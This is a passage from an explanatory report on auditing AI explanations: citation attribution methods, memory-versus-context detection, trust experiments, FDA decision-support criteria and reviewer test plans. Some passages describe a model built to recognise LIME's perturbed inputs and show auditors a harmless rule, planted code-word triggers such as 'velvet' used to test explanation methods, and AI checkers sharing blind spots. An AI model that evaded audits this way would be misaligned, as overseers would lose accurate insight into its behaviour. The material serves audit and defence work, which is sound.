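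Suppose the clinician's tool retrieves two passages, A and B, that each state the interaction between fluconazole and warfarin. The model did not learn the interaction in training. The log-odds of the model stating it are −4 with neither passage and 4 with either or both.

| Passages present | Model's log-odds | Linear fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −4 | −2 |
| A only | 4 | 2 |
| B only | 4 | 2 |
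| Both | 4 | 6 |

Leave-one-out starts with both passages and removes one at a time. Removing either leaves the log-odds at 4, so each passage scores 0. A linear fit without lasso's penalty gives −2 + 4 × A + 4 × B, so each passage scores 4. ContextCite's penalty would lower these weights slightly.

The zeros show that the model could have done without either passage alone, but a reviewer would be wrong to conclude that it could have done without both. The score of 4 correctly suggests that the passages matter, but it is an average. Adding A raises the log-odds by 8 when B is absent and by nothing when B is present. A reviewer would therefore be wrong to expect the statement to become less likely if only A were removed.

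Neither score shows which passage the model used. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that are easy to confuse. Removing one copy of a fact shows whether the answer needs that particular passage, and removing every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but no combination of removals shows which copy the model used.

The linear scores also shrink as more passages repeat the same information. If five passages each suffice, a linear fit that weights all 32 combinations of kept and removed passages equally gives each passage a score of only 0.5, although removing all five would lower the log-odds by 8. Only one of those combinations removes all five, so a run that samples 32 combinations at random would miss it about 36% of the time, and ContextCite would then score every passage at zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a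 linear surrogate may fail when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on removals not used to fit it. That check could miss the same combination, so removing all the passages that state the interaction is a more direct test.

Real documents often repeat the same fact. Yuan and colleagues found that for 19.5% of questions about long reports and papers, a required fact also appeared outside the location listed in the dataset. For financial reports, the share was 54%. They then tested four models on questions that each had answered correctly with such a copy in the input. In 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, it still answered correctly when they hid the listed location but not when they hid every known copy. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model. Another limitation is that a language model located the copies, although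 two people who checked a sample mostly agreed with it.

### When the model already knows the fact

If the model knows the interaction from training, the log-odds may stay near 4 even with no passages, in which case every passage will score about zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this as a consequence of measuring what caused the answer instead of what supports it. Trinh and colleagues consider it a fault because a reader could discard a passage she needs to verify the answer.

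Researchers tested ContextCite and three other methods on models before and after training them on material that also appeared in the context. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the passage rankings from before and after training was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Which passages seemed most important therefore depended heavily on what the model had already learned.

This may not count against the methods. A passage may have less effect on a model that already knows its contents, and someone checking whether a citation is faithful would then want a lower score. The more serious problem is that a low score could mean that the guideline is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model already knew the interaction.

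Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to separate passages that were in the model's training material from passages that were not, using 1,987 questions about cybersecurity. They conclude that the methods cannot do this. However, their labels record what the model was trained on, and a model can still use a passage in its prompt that was also in its training material. The failure shows that the scores do not reveal what is in a model's memory, which is slightly different from whether the model used its memory to answer.

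### Ten methods for telling memory from context

Abbas and colleagues had more suitable labels for that second question. They had already changed dates and other numbers in the passages to sort claims by whether the model followed the passages or its memory. They used these labels to compare ten methods on six models.

| What the methods measure | Number of methods | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
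| How much the passages change the model's prediction of the disputed number | 2 | 0.79 |
| How much the passages change the probability of the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| What happens when the analyst removes or isolates passages | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether the passages support the claim, or which source the model seems to prefer | 2 | 0.46–0.51 |

The two best methods use only the token that matters. In a sentence about a film from 1977, most of the words would be the same whatever the year, so averaging over the sentence dilutes the signal. The analyst instead compares the model's prediction at "1977" with and without the passages. If the model already gave that year a high probability without the passages, adding them changes little, which suggests that the claim came from memory.

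Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across the six models. Abbas and colleagues ran the actual ContextCite software on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507, no better than chance. They suggest that removing a passage tests something different from changing what the passages say. Changing the year everywhere forces the model to choose between its memory and its sources, but removing one passage that gives the year as 1977 does not, because another passage may still supply it.

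The average of 0.79 also overstates how well the two best methods perform. One of the six models had only six claims from memory, and the methods scored highest on it. On the two models with the most such claims, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, they scored between 0.67 and 0.74. The researchers also specified which number the methods should examine. When one method scanned every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers instead, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

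Claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages came from memory 13.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% for other claims. A method can therefore do fairly well just by detecting which claims the model can produce without passages. Among those claims, AUROC fell to 0.651. The answer to the clinician's question about a textbook interaction probably belongs in this group.

### Why detection did not produce useful warnings

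Because few claims come from the model's memory, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct warnings. Suppose 8% of 1,000 claims come from memory, close to the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, and the rest come from the passages. A detector that classifies 70% of each group correctly would flag 56 claims from memory and wrongly flag 276 from the passages.

| | From memory | From passages | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
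| Flagged | 56 | 276 | 332 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 644 | 668 |

Only 56 of the 332 flags are right, or about 17%. This is twice the rate she would get by checking claims at random, but the clinician would have to look into a third of all claims. From a correct flag, she would learn only that the claim came from memory, not whether it is true.

If missing a claim from memory is c times as bad as a false flag, such warnings are worthwhile only when the share of correct flags is above 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the flags must be correct. None of the six models reached half, however few claims the researchers flagged, and the highest share was 45%.

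Counting a false flag as heavily as a miss is harsh, since a false flag only sends the reader to check a sound citation. If a miss counts five times as much, the threshold falls to 16.7%, and the detector in the table just passes. At that ratio, the largest reduction in weighted error that Abbas and colleagues found was 46%, for Qwen2.5-14B with 35% of claims flagged. A reviewer auditing a sample of answers might accept checking that many claims, but a clinician between patients probably would not.

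### Model runs and access

ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 times for each answer. The analyst can do these runs in parallel and reuse them for every statement in the answer. Leave-one-out needs one run per sentence plus one, so the Antarctica example would take 99 runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are feasible only for a few documents. Five documents need 32 runs, and twenty need more than a million.

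Newer methods need much less computation. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster by reusing calculations, testing whole paragraphs before sentences, and substituting a smaller model from the same family. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Using a smaller model needs some care when the question is whether the larger one answered from memory, because the smaller model may not know a fact that the larger one does, and removing a passage would then affect the smaller model more.

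*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a surrogate trained once for each language model instead of once for each answer. AT2 learns which attention heads best predict the effect of removing text. Training takes about 64,000 runs, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one run. AT2's scores were about as accurate as those from ContextCite's approach. ARC-JSD, a method from 2026, removes one sentence at a time and requires about as much computation as leave-one-out, but it measures the change in the model's whole prediction.

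All these methods need more than the text of an answer. AT2 needs the model's internal attention weights. ContextCite, leave-one-out and the token-level contrast need the probability the model assigns to particular words under an altered input. Abbas and colleagues state that closed frontier models do not expose these probabilities. The company running such a model could calculate them, but an outside examiner may be able to use only the planting and substitution tests.

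## What a professional can check in a single case

A clinician with a patient waiting can check an AI model's answer against the sources it cites, the patient's record and her own training. She cannot remove a passage and rerun the model, or see the probability the model gave to any word. A lawyer with an AI-drafted brief is in much the same position. Both have enough information to catch many errors, but they have to use it to check the output.

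### Opening the source

Suppose the tool tells the clinician to test the patient's INR within a week and cites a guideline. She can look up the guideline to check whether it exists, is current, covers patients like hers and recommends a test within that time.

A professional who has checked the cited guideline still won't know whether the model used it or what the tool left out. The search may have returned a second guideline that recommends a test within three days, and the model may have left it out of the answer. Or the search may have missed that guideline. The answer looks the same either way, so she has to search for contrary evidence herself, for instance in an interaction database that the tool did not cite. That takes longer than opening a link and uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

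Even opening every link may take too long. At two minutes per source, checking an answer with 13 citations, about the average for one of the models that Seo and colleagues tested, would take 26 minutes. A professional can reasonably start with the claims that would change the treatment, such as the timing of the blood test, and leave the sentence about liver enzymes until last. Because unsupported claims tend to cluster in certain answers, one bad citation is a good reason to check the rest.

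A lawyer also needs to check whether a later court has overruled a case that the brief cites accurately, as in the Lexis+ AI answer about abortion law. The lawyer can find this out from a citator, an index of how later courts have treated each decision.

### Comparing a feature list with the patient's record

Suppose the hospital also has software that estimates this patient's risk of serious bleeding at 12%, compared with 4% for the average patient. In its feature list, age accounts for 5 percentage points of the difference, reduced kidney function for 2 and fluconazole for 1.

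The clinician can start by comparing the inputs with the patient's record, which requires no knowledge of the model. If the software has the patient's age as 87 and she is 78, the score is unreliable even if the list describes the model faithfully.

She can also compare the weights with what she knows about bleeding, and she might expect fluconazole to count for more than 1 point. The model may give the interaction too little weight, or the surrogate may misdescribe a model that handles it properly. The model and the surrogate could also both be right, if many patients in the baseline take similar drugs. She can't tell which is true from her medical knowledge, because she can use it only to judge whether the list is plausible.

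If the software lets her edit the inputs, she can remove fluconazole and see how far the score falls. This tests the model directly, though only for one drug in one patient. If she can't edit them, an odd list can give her a reason to set the score aside and rely on the blood test, but she can learn very little from a reassuring one.

### How citations affect trust

Two experiments from 2024 measured whether citations make people trust an AI answer more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions.

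| Citations shown | Average trust (out of 10) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the researchers estimated that a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points. With random citations, the gain was 0.27 points smaller, or about 0.13.

According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random. The evidence for this is weak. The paper compares random citations with no citations only for answers where participants had checked the citation, and it found no significant difference there. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten, so the effects are less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

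The website in this experiment sent the chatbot's finished answer to Google and attached the top results as citations, so none of the citations could have been faithful. They still increased participants' trust in the answers.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people in the United States. Everyone saw the same answers from Google's AI search feature to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The researchers changed only what surrounded the text. Participants who saw links to sources rated their trust 0.091 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw none.

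The effect was small, about 1.5% of the scale's range. It was significant on three of the nine questions, but on neither of the two health questions. In a stricter test, which reshuffled participants between groups 500 times, an effect this large appeared by chance about 3% of the time.

Li and Aral also swapped one link for a broken one on five questions, and for a working link to an irrelevant page on two. Trust hardly changed, which shows that people don't react to one bad link among good ones. Li and Aral conclude more broadly that references raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated, but they changed only one link per answer. The narrower finding is still worrying for a clinician who acts on the one claim that the bad link was supposed to support.

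The irrelevant links, which are closer to the citation failures that now seem most common, appeared on only two questions. The study's estimate of their effect is too imprecise to rule out that they cancelled the whole gain in trust.

Google had also supplied two faulty citations of its own, and anyone who opened the sources could have seen the mistakes. Its answer on adult vaccines recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, while the cited article gave a much wider age range. Its answer on fighting inflation cited an article about fighting deflation.

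In both experiments, members of the public reported how much they trusted an answer. Neither experiment measured whether anyone acted on a wrong answer. A pharmacist who reads about drug interactions every day may react differently to a numbered citation.

### How often people look

Ding and colleagues recorded whether participants hovered over a citation, which displayed the source's web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 hovered over at least one.

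Counting a mouse movement as a check is very generous. The movement reveals the page's address but none of its content, and someone could trigger it by accident. Accidents may partly explain why 58% of participants given five citations checked at least one, compared with 25% of those given one. The share of answers for which anyone read the source was probably well below 10%. However, the participants were asking casual questions for a small payment and had little reason to be careful.

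Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for a theory that trusting something means not monitoring it, so people check when they are already suspicious. The data are also consistent with people losing trust because of what they found. When participants checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, slightly below the average for answers with no citation. Even a glance at the address may have been enough to remove the unearned trust. However, checking a random citation did not lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

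Links also led Li and Aral's participants to spend about six seconds longer on each question and to make roughly one extra click for every three answers. The click count covered the whole page, including the rating scales, so it doesn't show how many people opened a source. An average of six extra seconds would not be enough to read a source. Participants paid the most attention to the first question they saw, but the researchers found no sign that participants noticed a bad link even on that question.

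In another version of the experiment, orange highlighting warned participants about doubtful statements, with or without green highlighting on well-supported ones. This lowered trust by 0.157 points, but participants also spent about five seconds less on each question. A warning that makes people more suspicious but less attentive is not much help to a clinician who has to decide which statement is wrong.

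### Court filings that nobody checked

Lawyers must check the legal claims in a filing, whatever tool drafted it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it.

In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a US case from February 2026, 14 of 60 cited cases did not exist. The citations had gone through three rounds of AI review, but the lawyer had not personally checked them.

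If each of the three rounds of review had independently missed one invented case in five, only one in 125 would have survived, and the draft would have needed about 1,750 invented cases for 14 to remain. The rounds must have missed a much larger share than that, or missed the same cases. Shared errors are quite likely when one language model reviews another's work, because both can fail to flag an invented citation with a plausible name and a real court.

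Automatic checking can work when the software looks something up, as Rao and colleagues' link-testing program did. A lawyer can do the same by entering each citation in a legal database. If a case does not open, the lawyer needs to find out why before anyone files the brief. That check would have exposed the 14 missing cases, but a lawyer still has to read the real ones to see whether they support the argument.

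The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI. It is evidence that the problem recurs, but it can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations. The list is partly crowd-sourced, so it depends on people noticing and reporting cases, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Many entries also involve general chatbots, so the total can't be used as a failure rate for legal research tools that retrieve real cases.

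Courts are also unusually good at exposing this kind of error. The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up a citation, and the judge may do so too. When a clinician reads an answer between appointments, nobody else has the job of checking its citations. If she acts on a citation that doesn't support the advice, the mistake may be discovered only if the patient is harmed, and perhaps not even then. The larger public record of failures in law therefore doesn't mean that lawyers check less carefully than doctors.

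### When the explanation shows a faulty model

The experiments on citations measured trust, but *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) measured clinical decisions. In this study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. *The Hospitalist* reports that each clinician saw nine cases between April 2022 and January 2023.

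For some cases, an AI model estimated whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive the estimate with an explanation and 231 to receive the estimate alone. The explanation was a heat map marking the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, which indicate a patient's age but not whether the patient has pneumonia. Malcom and Smith report the results in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article for the University of Michigan, where the researchers worked.

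| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from about 73% without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Reasonably accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Reasonably accurate model, with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |

The heat maps did not help clinicians recover from the biased model's effect. Based on these figures, AI advice without an explanation would lower average accuracy if more than about a fifth of cases resembled the biased ones.

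The explanation in this case was faithful. The heat map pointed to the fault, and a clinician who understood it should have rejected the advice. Jabbour, the study's first author, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not how the model used them, so a clinician who saw the ribs highlighted may not have realised that the model was estimating age.

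The experiment shows that a developer can't assume clinicians will notice an obvious fault, even when the explanation points to it. It doesn't show that they would ignore such a fault in a feature list, which could be clearer. "Age over 80 added 40 percentage points to the chance of pneumonia" is much harder to misread than a coloured patch over a rib.

Other experiments have found that explanations add little. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the conditions in that order, so seeing the same scans again may account for part of the gain from the prediction.

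The same review describes an experiment that compared LIME with counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the output to change. The 118 non-expert participants understood the counterfactuals better, were more satisfied with them, and trusted them more, though greater trust is good only if the model is reliable.

A study can show whether explanations reduce overreliance, which means following wrong advice, only if some of the advice in it is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit in its title, but all the advice in that study was correct, so a participant who followed every recommendation without thinking would have got a perfect score.

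An explanation is most likely to help when it contains something the professional can check faster than she can redo the whole decision. For example, she can catch a wrong age in a feature list by looking at the patient's record, and she can check a quotation from a guideline by following a link to the page. She can't check a weight of 5 percentage points for age, because she has nothing to compare it with. The benefit of such checks is a reasonable inference from how these explanations work, but the experiments described here did not test it directly.

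A hospital could test whether its own staff notice when the list of reasons for an AI's output is faulty. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one way to do this. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions so that the reasons no longer made sense, but kept the AI's recommended insulin dose the same. If clinicians decided differently with the shuffled list than with the real one, that would suggest they were paying attention to the reasons. The study used ten cases, and a hospital would need more.

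### The US test for software that professionals can review

US law gives the professional's ability to check a formal role. Some software that advises clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so its developer does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains:

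1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not direct it.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment would fail the first criterion because it analysed X-rays. The clinician's search tool is more likely to meet it. One example in the guidance is software that gives a professional information about known interactions between the drugs they enter. Such software is not a device if it also meets the fourth criterion. A version for patients would be a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

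For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input, and how good that information has to be
- a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

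These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. They are not binding, and a developer can use another approach if it enables independent review.

Under the guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is therefore a device however well it explains its output. Similarly, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems may fall outside regulation, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours does not.

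The FDA says it also considers how automated the software is, but it sets no threshold for how much automation is too much. In its guidance, it describes automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The FDA says urgency makes this bias worse.

### Whether citations or a feature list would pass

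The guidance does not cover citations from language models or surrogate explanations, but its recommendations and examples give a fairly good idea of what each could contribute.

| What the professional should receive | Answer with citations | Risk score with a feature list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose, users and patients | No | No |
| Inputs the software used | Partly, since it may have read passages it didn't cite | Partly, since a short list leaves features out |
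| How the developer built and tested it | No | No |
| How the advice fits this patient | Only if the answer discusses the patient | Partly |
| The studies or guidelines relied on | Yes, if the citations are faithful and she can open them | No |
| The variables that influenced the advice | No | Yes, if the list is faithful |

Neither would be enough alone. A developer would also have to describe at least the software's purpose and how it was built and tested.

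Citations come closer to being enough for a tool that summarises published evidence. In one of the guidance's examples, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The software fails because the professional can't read the full study reports and because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient. Working citations to the right studies would fix much of this, but a citation to an article behind a paywall might not.

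The guidance also describes more information than citations usually provide. In an example that passes, software for choosing cancer drugs shows the professional how its developers selected the studies and how strong each one is. That would help her judge whether the tool had left out contrary evidence, which she can't learn from a list of links.

In another example, software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the professional cannot see the main variables that influenced its advice. A feature list from LIME or SHAP would appear to show them. But the guidance recommends no test of whether such a list is faithful, so a developer could supply a misleading one and seem to have followed the recommendation.

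"Basis" could mean the evidence for the recommendation or whatever led the software to produce it. The guidance suggests both, since it refers to evidence that the professional can assess for herself but also to studies "being relied upon" and variables that "influenced" the output.

For citations, the first meaning fits the law's purpose better. The aim is for the clinician to use her own judgment, and she can do that with a sound guideline even if the model found it after writing the answer. Under the second meaning, a tool that adds citations afterwards would fail even when every citation was correct.

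A feature list can satisfy only the second meaning, and only if it is faithful. To judge the score itself, the clinician needs to check the clinical studies to see how accurate the model was for patients like hers.

The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is intended to enable, not what professionals do with it. The guidance says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it doesn't call for evidence that anyone opens the sources. A tool with excellent citations could therefore qualify even if its users almost never read them. Similarly, a clinician can consult a general search tool in an emergency even if the developer intended it for routine use.

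Even with enough time, a professional can't check everything an AI output is based on. She can open a guideline and disagree with it, but she can't repeat the developer's validation studies or find out whether the model behaves as described. Unless somebody else has tested the system, she has to rely on the developer's word.

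## What an independent review of the system has to test

A hospital can have someone other than the developer test the tool. With the right access, a reviewer can draw hundreds of cases, alter the inputs and rerun the model, which no clinician can do between appointments. The reviewer's results may deserve more trust than the developer's, depending partly on what the reviewer is independent of.

### What the reviewer should be independent of

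The reviewer shouldn't gain from a favourable result. Someone who built part of the system, hopes to work for the developer, or needs its permission to publish has a reason to be lenient. Payment by the developer is harder to avoid, because often no one else is willing to pay. A fee agreed in advance and a right to publish any result help, though the reviewer may still want to be hired again.

A reviewer with no stake in the result can still be misled if the developer supplies the test cases, because the developer may have picked cases the system handles well or tuned the system on them. The reviewer should instead draw cases at random from the system's real use and keep them secret until the test.

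The choice of test cases also matters for surrogates because LIME's altered copies often look unlike any real applicant. A developer could build a model that recognises these copies and applies a harmless rule to them, but a different rule to real applicants. LIME would then describe the harmless rule. To catch this, the reviewer has to test the explanation on realistic applicants and compare the scores with decisions the bank has already made.

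The reviewer also has to work independently of the system's own account, because asking the clinical tool whether it used the guideline only produces another output to check. The reviewer can't take the system's numbers at face value either. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives the example of a model that output a probability of 0.896 that a patient needed immediate care, with a "confidence" of 0.632. Delaunay worked out that the confidence score is a fixed formula for how concentrated the probabilities are. The score can help rank answers from more to less likely to be right, but a hospital would be mistaken to read it as a 63% chance that the answer is right.

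### Whether a second AI model is independent

Developers often have a second language model check the first one's output. Suppose 10% of a tool's claims are wrong and the checker catches 80% of errors in general. If it also catches 80% of this tool's errors, 2% of all claims are wrong and unflagged. But if both models learned the same outdated advice from the same web pages, the checker might catch only 30% of the tool's errors, which leaves 7%. Using a model from another company doesn't rule this out, because companies train on much of the same public text.

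The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks assess risk across models as well as in each one, because shared data, assumptions or methods could affect several at once. A shared weakness may explain why three rounds of AI review let 14 invented cases into a US court filing, although nobody has shown the cause.

To measure the overlap, a reviewer can have experts find real errors in the tool's answers, then count how many the second model misses. The second model could score much better on a general benchmark or on errors inserted for the test. If it catches 90% of inserted errors but 40% of the tool's real ones, the two models may share blind spots, or the real errors may just be harder to spot. Either way, the hospital should plan on the second model catching only 40% of the tool's errors.

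The second model is more useful when it adds information the first one lacked, for instance by looking up a citation in a database. It can also rerun the first model with some passages removed. The evidence then comes from how the answer changed, so the second model's own information about warfarin matters less.

### A test plan for citations

The table lists the tests in order of the access they need.

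| Test | What the reviewer does | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Looks up every cited source in a sample of answers | The answers |
| Support | Has experts judge whether each source supports its claim | The answers and the full sources |
| Unedited control | Reruns each question with the same passages | A way to supply passages and rerun the model |
| Changed source | Alters a fact wherever it appears in the passages and reruns | The same |
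| Removed source | Removes the cited passage, then every passage that states the fact, and reruns after each step | The same |

Two experts should independently grade each citation without knowing which system or version produced it, and a third can settle disagreements. They should read the source itself and not only the extract the tool displays, because the extract may leave out an exception in the next paragraph. They should also record whether the source is current.

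For the changed-source test, the reviewer might replace "within a week" with "within ten days" in every passage about fluconazole and warfarin. A small change is best because a model can reasonably ignore an absurd one. If the tool still recommends a week, it didn't take the interval from the passages. To check whether citations depend more on wording than on meaning, the reviewer can also run the planting test described earlier.

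A control run with nothing removed is necessary because many tools give slightly different answers each time. Suppose removing the cited passage changes the claim in 15% of cases, but the claim also changes in 11% of control runs. The removal then accounts for only about 4 percentage points, and a reviewer without the control would report nearly four times the real effect.

Most products don't let a customer choose the passages, so the developer has to provide a test version that does. The reviewer should ask both the same ordinary questions to check that they behave alike.

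### A test plan for surrogate explanations

| Test | What the reviewer does | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | Compares the surrogate's outputs with the model's on recent real cases not used to fit it | The surrogate, the case data and the model's scores |
| Repeated runs | Explains the same case many times with different random samples | The explanation software and a way to query the model |
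| Agreement | Explains the same case with other methods and baselines | A way to query the model |
| Predicted and actual effects | Changes a feature and compares the new score with what the explanation implied | The same |
| Known reasons | Runs the explanation software on a model whose rule the reviewer wrote | The explanation software and realistic data |

The reviewer should test a surrogate's fidelity on a random sample of applicants, but a surrogate that relies on the wrong feature can still score well on that sample, as in the earlier example of debts and credit cards. The reviewer should therefore add real applicants for whom normally correlated features diverge, and report the results for that group separately. SHAP values aren't meant to predict scores for other applicants, so this test applies mainly to LIME and global surrogates.

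Repeated runs and comparisons between methods can reveal a problem but can't confirm that an explanation is right. When methods disagree, the reviewer has to decide which question the bank claims its list answers.

The test of actual effects is the closest to what the applicant needs. In the refused man's list, debt accounted for 9 percentage points of his 21% risk of default. Suppose the reviewer sets his debt to the average level and the score falls only to 18%. The Shapley value may still be correct, because debt could matter mainly in combination with the missed payment. But if the bank tells him that his debt accounts for 9 points, he will expect a much larger improvement from paying it off. Repeating the test for a few hundred applicants would show how far a typical list misleads people who read it that way.

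A reviewer can test the bank's explanation software without access to the bank's model by using a model whose reasons are known. The reviewer could write a rule that uses debt and ignores credit cards, apply it to real applicant data, and count how often the software lists credit cards as a reason. This tests the software and its settings, so the result is most informative if the reviewer's model resembles the bank's in type and complexity. The software could still fail on a more complicated rule in the bank's model.

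The reviewer should also recompute a sample of lists that the bank has already sent out. A bank might test one version of its software and use another, or shorten the lists before sending them.

### How many cases to check

If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that fails 1% of the time, the chance of finding no failures in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A reviewer who finds no failures in 300 randomly sampled cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

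The same formula gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| True failure rate | Cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

A single hospital pharmacy could collect the 59 cases needed to test for a common fault, but ruling out a rare one would take many more.

A reviewer can allow for one failure by planning a larger sample. One failure in 473 cases supports the same 1% limit as none in 299, but only if the reviewer chooses the plan before starting. If the reviewer checks 299 cases, finds one failure and only then extends the sample to 473, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

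The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but citations in the same answer aren't, because bad ones tend to cluster. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of citations per answer and r is the correlation between them. With ten citations per answer and a correlation of 0.3, 300 citations provide only about as much information as 81 independent ones, so finding no failures puts an upper bound of roughly 3.6% on the failure rate. Checking one random citation from each of 300 answers would be more informative, but it requires collecting many more answers.

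An overall limit can also hide a high failure rate in a small group of questions. If 15 of the 300 questions concern blood thinners and none of those answers fails, the failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 18%. A hospital that cares most about those drugs should sample them separately.

### An audit of decision models

Delaunay ran several of these tests on five open decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Decision models are language models that give a probability for each option on a list and write no text. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and others soon followed with open versions. Hospitals and businesses can use them to sort cases or screen messages. The models give no reasons, so an outsider who can only query one has to explain it by perturbation.

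To create cases with known reasons, he gave the models a secret rule to treat a routine patient note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet". Without the rule, the models gave these notes less than a 2% chance of being emergencies. He then kept the cases where a model followed the rule and checked whether each explanation method ranked the code words at the top. The table shows the share of code words that each method found for four of the models.

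| Secret rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two code words | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three code words | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two code words together | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The methods differed most when several words could each trigger the result. Leave-one-out tends to miss such words, just as it tends to miss passages that state the same fact. With three such words, LIME did little better than a random ranking, which found 40% of them.

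KernelSHAP scored perfectly at finding the code words, but it gave them equal credit whether the model needed both words or just one of them. To tell these rules apart, Delaunay had to calculate interactions between pairs of words. Interactions calculated from probabilities identified the rule in 82% of the cases with two alternative words and 57% of those with three. Using log-odds instead raised these figures to 100% and 89%.

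The number of tests was also small. The two rows for alternative words are each based on 28 evaluations. The paper describes these as all the cases where a model followed the rule, but the rates it reports for following the rule imply far more. The random ranking found none of the words under one rule and 40% under another, which is surprisingly uneven and suggests that many of the cases were nearly the same.

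Sampling also affected the results. On ten inputs, Delaunay compared the ranking each method produced from fewer queries with the ranking it produced from 1,024. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the rank correlations were between 0.60 and 0.67 with 128 queries and between 0.78 and 0.84 with 512, so the order of the reasons was still not fully stable at 512.

In another test, he wrote emergency notes that mixed real warning signs, such as very low blood pressure, with distracting sentences about worried relatives. About half of the words that the methods ranked highest came from the warning signs, compared with a third for a random ranking. This is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the warning signs are what the model should have used, which may differ from what it did use. The test used the smallest model, which classified only 64% of the notes correctly when choosing among three levels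 of urgency. It may have relied on the wrong words even when it was right, and a faithful explanation would then have scored badly.

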